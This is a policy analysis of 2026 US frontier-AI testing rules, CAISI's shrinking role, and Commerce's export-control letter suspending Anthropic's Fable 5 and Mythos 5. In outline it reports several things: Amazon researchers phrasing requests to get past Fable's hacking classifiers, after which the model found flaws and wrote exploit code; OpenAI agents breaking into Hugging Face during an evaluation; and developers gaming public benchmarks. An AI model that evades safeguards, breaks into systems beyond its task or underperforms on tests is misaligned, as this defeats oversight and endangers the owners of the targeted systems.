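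Each agency that tested a model had 30 days to share the results with the institute, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If any of them found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and suggest how to reduce the risk. A company would therefore have dealt mainly with the institute, even when other agencies did the secret work. The institute and the Energy Department would each report to the President at least once a year.

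NSM-25 also called for a group of the security agencies' chief AI officers to coordinate how those agencies bought, used and evaluated AI on their own secret systems. The group therefore did not direct the institute's tests.

### What the agencies carried out

Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum, before most of its deadlines. The NSA and the Energy Department had until 21 February 2025 to build their testing capabilities, and the first annual reports were due that July. Much of this work is classified, so outsiders can't tell how much the agencies completed. The NNSA's work with Anthropic on nuclear questions shows that at least some of the work went ahead.

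The institute chaired the interagency task force on testing, and NIST described the task force as a way of carrying out the memorandum. The Department of Energy brought in ten of its national laboratories, and the members planned joint risk assessments and exercises in which experts try to trigger unwanted behavior in a model. By December 2024, the institute and its British counterpart had published results from pre-release tests of two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

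The Trump administration kept the office but renamed it CAISI and changed its public purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). CAISI continued the testing and also began to evaluate Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek's models fell short on accuracy, security and cost, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

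In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in 2024 and had since renegotiated them to fit the new administration's instructions, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI thus had access to models from five leading American developers. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said CAISI was the right part of government to do this work. A month later Trump chose other agencies to lead the testing of models' hacking ability.

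### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. That was the immediate background to Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. Section 3 of the order, on frontier models, gave Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to set up the tests.

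Section 3(a) requires a classified benchmark, a set of tests for comparing models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The three departments must also choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not know how close its model is to the threshold. The NSA director decides whether a model meets it after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. Commerce must be consulted on the benchmark's design, but the director isn't required to consult it on this decision.

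The text in the Federal Register is slightly ambiguous because "such a determination" could mean the choice of threshold or the verdict on a particular model. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, take it to mean the verdict, with the agencies setting the threshold together.

Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework with three steps. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Finally, it can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

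Suppose a developer wants to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 31 October. It asks in September whether the model is covered, and the NSA director decides that it is. Government testers can then use the model from 1 October. On 31 October the partners receive it and start looking for flaws in their own systems. Section 3 sets no minimum time for the partners to have the model to themselves, so the developer chooses the date of public release. The section also has no procedure for what happens if the testers find something alarming.

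Section 3(c) bars officials from reading the section as authority to require a licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. But it does not limit their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used export-control law to restrict two Anthropic models.

A developer that disagrees with the NSA director has little recourse. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the record is classified and the order sets no standard for the decision. Section 5 of the order also denies outsiders any right they could enforce in court.

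| Body | Testing role under NSM-25 (2024) | Section 3 of Order 14409 (June 2026) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Companies' main contact; leads unclassified tests | Consulted through NIST, but not listed for the NSA director's decision | Not an addressee |
| Defense, through the NSA | Classified cyber tests | Joint lead; the NSA director decides which models are covered | Drafts standard test methods |
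| Treasury | None | Joint lead | Helps with a strategy for managing AI risks |
| Homeland Security, including CISA | Helps with chemical and biological tests | Joint lead; CISA's head consulted on the decision | Helps with the risk strategy |
| National Cyber Director and science adviser | None | Consulted on the framework and the decision | Review the test methods |
| Energy, including the NNSA | Leads nuclear tests | Not named | Helps with the risk strategy |
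| Director of National Intelligence | None | Not named | Drafts standard test methods with the NSA |
| State | None | Not named | Plans how to share findings on foreign AI with allies |

Treasury may have the lead role partly because of its secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who said that companies and infrastructure operators trusted him as "a sober actor". Those operators are the most likely trusted partners. Energy's omission follows from the order's subject, which is hacking rather than nuclear risk. State's omission matters if the government ever has to decide whether to give an ally's bank or cybersecurity agency early access to a model.

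### The memorandum that replaced NSM-25

On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It mainly concerns the AI that soldiers and intelligence officers use. Agencies must buy the most advanced models from several suppliers and end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies must also help AI companies guard their models against theft.

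NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". This ended CAISI's formal role as the companies' main contact, other agencies' duty to send CAISI their results, the Energy Department's duty to test for nuclear risks, and the annual reports to the President. Trump addressed NSPM-11 to 15 officials but not to the Commerce Secretary, who had been an addressee of NSM-25.

The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work to two White House officials, the science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Both officials review the methods before any publication.

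In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, described testing as moving from a civilian standards body into the security agencies. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under Biden, disagreed and saw more continuity than change.

Horowitz's argument is strong for the agencies' own purchases. NSM-25 already left each agency to evaluate the models it planned to use and assigned classified cyber tests to the NSA. Nguyen's description better fits the testing of commercial models, where Commerce lost its central role. Neither June document gave that role to anyone else for biological, chemical and nuclear risks, though a classified annex to NSPM-11, due in early September, may have.

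### How the government came to choose trusted partners

In April 2026 the company Anthropic began the practice of giving selected organisations early access to a model, when it gave Mythos Preview to a group of key institutions so that they could prepare for its wider release.

In June, before the framework existed, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. None of the three departments that lead under section 3 made the request.

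OpenAI agreed, and officials approved access case by case. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick reportedly still called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to warn him against a public release without prior approval. Altman wrote in a memo that this arrangement was "not our preferred long-term model". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, about two weeks after the request became known.

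If Lutnick made that call, he was asking for something close to the preclearance that section 3(c) does not authorise. The order left OpenAI free to refuse, but the government had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market that same month, so it is hard to describe OpenAI's consent as entirely voluntary.

A second report supports the same conclusion but relies on one unnamed source. The White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, and CNBC's source said it would let the White House approve which companies could use new models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* contrasts this with the official position in section 3(b), under which the developer and the government are supposed to choose together.

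Early access helps defence, since a bank can fix flaws before criminals have the same tool, but it also gives recipients a commercial advantage over competitors who have to wait. Under the order, officials should help organisations including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools. Jam Kraprayoon, a researcher at IAPS, warned that a powerful model alone won't do much for a hospital with a small security team, because the hospital also needs software suited to its work and people to install it.

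### What is known about the August framework

On 3 August, two days after the deadline, a White House official said the framework had been finished on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the official would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it.

The next day officials showed it to invited companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms. Google also attended, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The government has not published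 a list of participants, and agreeing to the framework does not mean that a company has handed over a model.

People who attended or heard about the briefings described the contents to the press. The details in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) are the fullest:

- A covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework defines neither term clearly.
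- The government must store models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and keep detailed logs of access.
- Officials from several offices carry out the review.
- Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release, though officials told companies that they might extend it to them later. Open-weight models are the hardest to control once they spread, but a voluntary American review would not cover the Chinese ones anyway. Joseph Hoefer, who advises on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

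At the end of August it was still unclear whether the programme was running. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, spoke of many conversations with frontier companies but did not name them or say whether any had provided an unreleased model. DiMolfetta noted that the "access" Kosiba wanted could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers or testing it against classified networks.

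The secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies by early September, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

### What CAISI still does and publishes

In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's account, describes the instruction as a pause. Five months later, CAISI had not resumed publishing them.

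Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two sources who said CAISI was still testing frontier models in July. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted the model in June, but the results apparently had little influence on that decision. CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, but no agency or company is legally required to follow their advice.

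The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in August after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director.

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. A loan from a federal technology fund raised CAISI's 2026 total to about $15 million. The published safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found some that the companies left out, but the public can currently learn more about these models from the British institute's tests than from CAISI's.

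Some work still becomes public in other ways. Scale AI published the chemistry test it built with CAISI, and in July NIST announced a separate platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Neither replaces a government report on what a particular new model can do.

Critics of the staff's informal reporting line to the White House fear that officials could soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more influence and money, ABC News reports. Both could happen, and without published results, outsiders would find it difficult to notice that findings had been softened.

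### Why keep the tests secret

Secrecy protects the test because a developer can train a model to do well or badly on public questions, and the score then no longer measures the model's ability. Publishing a realistic hacking test may also reveal software flaws that nobody has fixed, or show an adversary which methods the United States worries about most.

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, so it knows which skills a serious attacker needs. A civilian office can't easily hire people with that experience or use what they know in an unclassified test. Companies also benefit from confidentiality, because an unreleased model is a trade secret. Brianna Rosen of IAPS, who reviewed the order more favorably than some others did, called the classified benchmarks and closer cooperation with industry important steps, but she also wanted them balanced with transparency and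 congressional oversight.

None of this requires CAISI to stop publishing. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made that case in a letter to two White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the administration to let the two bodies work together. He argued that CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products, and that other researchers could build on its open findings. His example is a good one because those models were already public and the reports protected people who might have used them.

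Secrecy is also harder to justify for the framework than for the benchmark. Trump's order allows the government to classify the tests and the threshold but does not extend that permission to the framework. Knowing how long a review lasts, how the government must store a model or what makes an organisation a trusted partner would do little to help a company cheat. Asked about this, the White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

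Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not govern such important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, complained of the opposite danger, a "de facto licensing regime". Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* adds the concern that firms outside the briefing may not take part because they know too little about the framework. McGuire and Thierer can't both be right about how strict the system is, but outsiders have no text to check.

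Another objection is political. The British defence institute RUSI argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that decisions about who may use these models are increasingly made outside open politics. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, "where it can be seen and questioned".

### Errors and gaps

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for giving the NSA both a role in setting the standard and the final decision on which models meet it. The NSA could label a harmless model as covered, which would delay the developer and waste officials' time. It could also miss a dangerous one. No outside expert could catch either mistake. Developers also can't check whether the agency treats competitors alike, which gives them less reason to volunteer.

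The NSA has its own interest in which models are declared covered. It has been using versions of Mythos experimentally to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to New York Times reporting that DiMolfetta cites. Declaring a model covered can give the government up to 30 days of early access. An agency that wants new hacking tools could therefore be tempted to set the threshold low. It might also be less eager than Treasury to have every newly found flaw fixed. There is no public evidence that the NSA has acted on either motive.

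Biology is the largest gap in subject matter. Testing under Section 3 measures only cyber capabilities, although researchers at Stanford have already used AI to help design viruses that attack bacteria. Theo Bearman of IAPS wanted the threshold to account for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for a model's ability to do AI research by itself. The August framework may be broader, since it reportedly refers to "national security risks" in general. For now, CAISI and the NNSA can test for these other dangers when companies agree, but the published orders of June 2026 don't require these tests.

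Starting with hacking was reasonable in June, because Mythos had just shown that the danger already existed and the NSA had people who could measure it. But the administration could have issued the order without rescinding the memorandum that assigned the biological and nuclear tests.

Models that a company keeps for its own use may also never come up for review, because the timetable's 30 days count back from a planned release to partners. Joe O'Brien of IAPS pointed out that developers use their strongest models internally first and may never release some of them. Models can also cause harm before release, as in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The America First Policy Institute proposed that developers disclose any system that reaches the benchmark's state-of-the-art level, whatever its stage of development.

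Even for models that enter the process, 30 days is a maximum and may be too short. Bearman noted that outside evaluators working with AI companies have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they had. He wanted longer access, a role for qualified independent testers, and a clear expectation of what a company must do about a bad result before it passes the model on.

### The Federation of American Scientists' repairs

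The federation proposes keeping the classified benchmark and the NSA director's final decision but having the Defense Department move the testing to federally funded research centres, which are non-profit laboratories that already do classified work for the government. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon and a security centre run by MITRE. Their contracts restrict outside work, so AI companies can't become their main funders.

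A developer would give the model to the assigned centre, which would test it in isolation and keep full logs. For each standard, the centre would report that the model exceeded the threshold, did not exceed it, or could not be classified. The NSA director would then decide using that record. This process is based on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors write the security report and an agency official accepts or rejects the risk.

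The Federation of American Scientists suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. The first-year figure is 3 to 7.5 times what Congress gives CAISI annually. The proposal would also add time to a review that some experts already consider too short.

These laboratories would be independent of the AI companies but much less independent of the NSA, because the Defense Department funds them. Their report would still make an arbitrary decision harder, because the director would have to overrule a written technical finding. The report would be a stronger check if the congressional intelligence committees could read it too.

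The federation's second proposed fix is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA and taking public comments. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, so that a small water utility could qualify on the same terms as a large cloud company. The federation wants to avoid repeating the example of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up in 2021 without publishing clear rules for membership. Most of the first members were large technology and security firms such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud, and CISA's advisers later told the agency to explain how others could join.

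Publishing the criteria would take little effort and reveal nothing about the tests, so the arguments for secrecy hardly apply. The federation wanted NIST to publish the criteria before the government chose any partners, but it proposed this in October, and officials had already been approving recipients for GPT-5.6 in June.

In September the federation had also proposed an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund outside evaluators. Its paper, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), argued that safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the companies or by evaluators they select. Government testing could reduce that dependence, but customers and other developers can't use results that the government doesn't share.

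## The June 2026 export-control letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order that relied on voluntary testing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone. Lutnick withdrew the requirement 18 days later. Until then the government had applied AI export controls almost entirely to chips and had never used them to decide who could use a finished model.

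### The launch and the Amazon report

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Fable 5 was the public version, and classifiers checked its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past the limit would still be far from anything dangerous.

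Before the launch, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, several outside firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved the release. Any such approval was informal, because Order 14409 does not provide for approvals.

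*Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that some officials had considered export controls during an earlier dispute over a South Korean telecommunications company with access to Mythos. They held off when Anthropic cut off the company's access.

Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to phrase requests that got past Fable's safeguards. The model then pointed out several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, according to Fortune (2026), but the government restricted only Anthropic's.

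Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not describe the bypass. A person close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

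### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

The export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any company incorporated outside the United States. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. A French engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa needed a licence, while a French colleague with a green card did not. An American using Fable on holiday in Lyon probably also needed one, because the letter covered destinations as well as people.

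Anthropic would have had to establish each user's location and legal status. It said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Identity checks like those banks use could eventually have classified many users, but they could not have been completed in one evening.

The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that this could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

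### The negotiations and the withdrawal

Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On Sunday more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's staff met Commerce officials and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on Monday 15 June. Officials also planned meetings with the CIA and the President's science adviser, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

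On 26 June Lutnick lifted the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Mythos came back first even though it was the less protected model. Commerce could name everyone who would receive it, while releasing Fable to the general public meant relying on the model's safeguards.

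Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passed the blocked requests to an older model. The new classifier also interrupts more ordinary programming work. Anthropic made four commitments, some of which continued existing work:

- to give government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
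- to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share threat reports before publishing them;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work with the government and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported.

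The letter had told Anthropic how to apply for a licence, but the two sides settled the matter by negotiation. This was faster than an application might have been, because State, Defense and Energy could have taken until day 39 just to make their first recommendations.

### What an is-informed letter does

Unlike most export controls, which apply to everyone who sells a listed item, an is-informed letter applies only to the company that receives it. It takes effect immediately, without a public draft or comment period. BIS has often used such letters for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, including Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. They usually concern particular buyers, and BIS often follows them with a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic instead covered everyone except Americans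 and US permanent residents.

Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. He also cited section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

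The regulation is an odd basis for a worldwide ban because it covers a short list of countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the law firm found no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

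Commerce could answer that an intelligence officer in Beijing can pose as a customer in Toronto. Anthropic already banned use of its products from within China, so a letter limited to China would have added little to the company's own rules. These points explain the order's breadth better than Lutnick did, but they justify checking customers' identities as much as they justify excluding every Canadian.

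### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Fable is a hosted model, so customers receive its answers but never its weights. If Commerce wanted its controls to cover ordinary users, it therefore had to treat something other than the weights as the export.

Rozenshtein argues that the case for controlling model weights is the simplest, because the weights are the technology. Giving the file to an employee who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident could count as a deemed export, even if the employee never leaves California. But a control on weights would not affect a customer who only sends the model questions.

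Fable's answers might also count as technology, which export law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. An answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool could qualify. On this theory Commerce could restrict such answers, but it would have a much weaker case for restricting a recipe or a summary of a contract. To justify blocking all of Fable's answers, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not keep the dangerous ones from foreign users. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone develop or make.

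The letter treated access itself as the export, which is the hardest position to defend. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a chatbot releases no technology. The user does not see the weights, design or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not in itself a release. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software or computing power was generally not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS the power to control remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked it.

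Commerce's best reply is probably that access can transfer part of the technology through distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of distillation.

The Harvard essay responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that people can hardly read. An expert can sometimes work backwards from the object code to the source, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot one. Distillation may be easier to do at scale, so the comparison isn't perfect, but Commerce would need more than the possibility of copying alone.

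In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export attorney, makes a broader case for the government. Loveless argues that export law has always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian product with military uses that the law exists to control. This is a good argument for giving Commerce the power, but it doesn't show that Congress has already done so, because that still depends on what "release" means.

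Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face. That seems fair for the weights and some dangerous answers, but Commerce has a weak case for banning all foreign use, judging by the published arguments. The letter went further than Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled weights but not use over the internet. The Trump administration had dropped that rule as too burdensome. When BIS restricted the rental of chips to Chinese companies in November 2026, it controlled the hardware instead of declaring remote use an export.

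It is unclear whether Treasury, which had received Amazon's warning, would have had better legal grounds. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency-powers statute that authorizes them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so Legion no longer has a ban to overturn, and the court may never rule on that argument.

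### The letter and section 3(c) of Order 14409

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence to distribute new models. Section 3(c) of the order bars officials from using its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing. The letter does not legally conflict with that limit, because Lutnick relied on the 2018 Act, and the order, as printed in the Federal Register, leaves powers under other laws intact.

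The order and the letter conflict much more as policy. A company reading the order on 2 June could reasonably have concluded that the government wanted voluntary cooperation before a release and would not demand a permit. Ten days later, a company that had let officials test its model in advance needed a permit. The administration could say that the order set the general approach and the letter dealt with an emergency, but it had published no standard for telling an emergency from an ordinary flaw.

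In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path, S&P Global reported. Anthropic could not have followed that path in June because the framework was not finished until August. Kessler's remark makes refusal riskier for later developers than the word "voluntary" suggests.

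### Who assessed the risk

Kessler was speaking on 14 July at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on his bureau's budget. His prepared statement, in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), did not mention Anthropic, but members asked him about it at length. He said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. State, Defense and Energy must have a chance to comment on licence applications, but for is-informed letters, he said, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process".

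In a letter of 18 June published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, in their reading, section 4817 requires before Commerce controls an emerging technology. Kessler's answer fits the regulation that Lutnick cited better than it fits the statute. If the letter to Anthropic depended on both, BIS's ability to send is-informed letters on its own may not settle the House members' question.

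Other officials were involved even though there was no formal review. Bessent had received Amazon's warning, White House officials had helped pass it on, and Cairncross joined the talks afterwards. But the departments with a regular role in export licensing had no guaranteed chance to object. The State Department might have asked what would happen to allied governments and companies that used the models to defend their networks, and the Energy Department might have asked what would happen to foreign researchers at its laboratories.

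Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, asked Kessler whether Jassy's warning had prompted the letter. He would not confirm that the call had taken place, and said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce.

That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the letter, but the tests apparently had little influence on the decision. CAISI may have praised the safeguards but also warned that the model would be dangerous if they failed. Or it may have formed its view of the safeguards only during the negotiations. The government has not published an assessment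 that would show which happened, and the account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic, the company it favours.

Two other officials focused on Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the day after the letter that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, gave a similar account in October. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports Michael's claim that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull the model back.

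| Point in dispute | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the letter | Sacks: officials asked for a fix or a withdrawal | Nobody had earlier described a national security threat |
| Anthropic's response | Sacks and Michael: it refused | Amodei explained why the bypass was narrow |
| Seriousness of the bypass | Sacks: it could make a "cyber weapon" work | It found minor flaws that other models could also find |
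| Basis for the letter | Kessler: the government's own evaluation | Apparently one report from Amazon |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Michael's two hours run from the refusal to the letter, while Anthropic's 90 minutes seem to run from the letter to the deadline, so both figures can be right. Both sides also describe conversations before the letter arrived, so it is hard to fully accept the claim in Fortune (2026), from a source familiar with Anthropic, that the company had no earlier word of a national security threat. Amodei may have thought he was discussing a technical fault while officials thought they were giving him a last chance.

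Kessler and Michael also gave different explanations. Kessler said that Commerce had judged the risk of letting the model spread. When asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, Michael said they were. The two explanations are compatible, because a company's refusal to fix a flaw can increase the risk. But the provisions Lutnick cited concern emerging technology and foreign military intelligence, and a company's lack of cooperation is not a ground under either.

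Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another possible motive, that officials were worried an organisation in China had gained access to Mythos. This would fit the letter's reference to military intelligence and help explain why it covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company.

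The Defense Department was in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and some commentators saw the letter as retaliation. The public evidence doesn't establish that. Amazon had reported a real bypass, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks while the dispute continued.

### The case for acting by letter

A few days' delay could matter if a bypass lets strangers use a model that Anthropic itself ranks above all but the best human hackers. An is-informed letter takes effect the same evening, while Commerce would have needed months to write a regulation and Congress longer to pass a law. BIS also had experience with such letters in the chip trade, and Michael cited past limits on encryption exports as a precedent.

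In response to the letter, Anthropic blocked the technique and promised government testers earlier access. In *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026), Kessler describes the episode as a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. At the hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. The administration had no licensing law, so the letter was one of the few ways it could show that it could act.

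How much safer shutting off Fable made anyone depends on whether attackers could get the same help from other models. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. If so, the shutdown took very little away from attackers. Officials may have worried less about the flaws in Amazon's report than about what else the technique might get Fable to do. Anthropic said none of its testers had found a universal bypass, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities, but it expected someone eventually would.

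### Objections from Anthropic and from Congress

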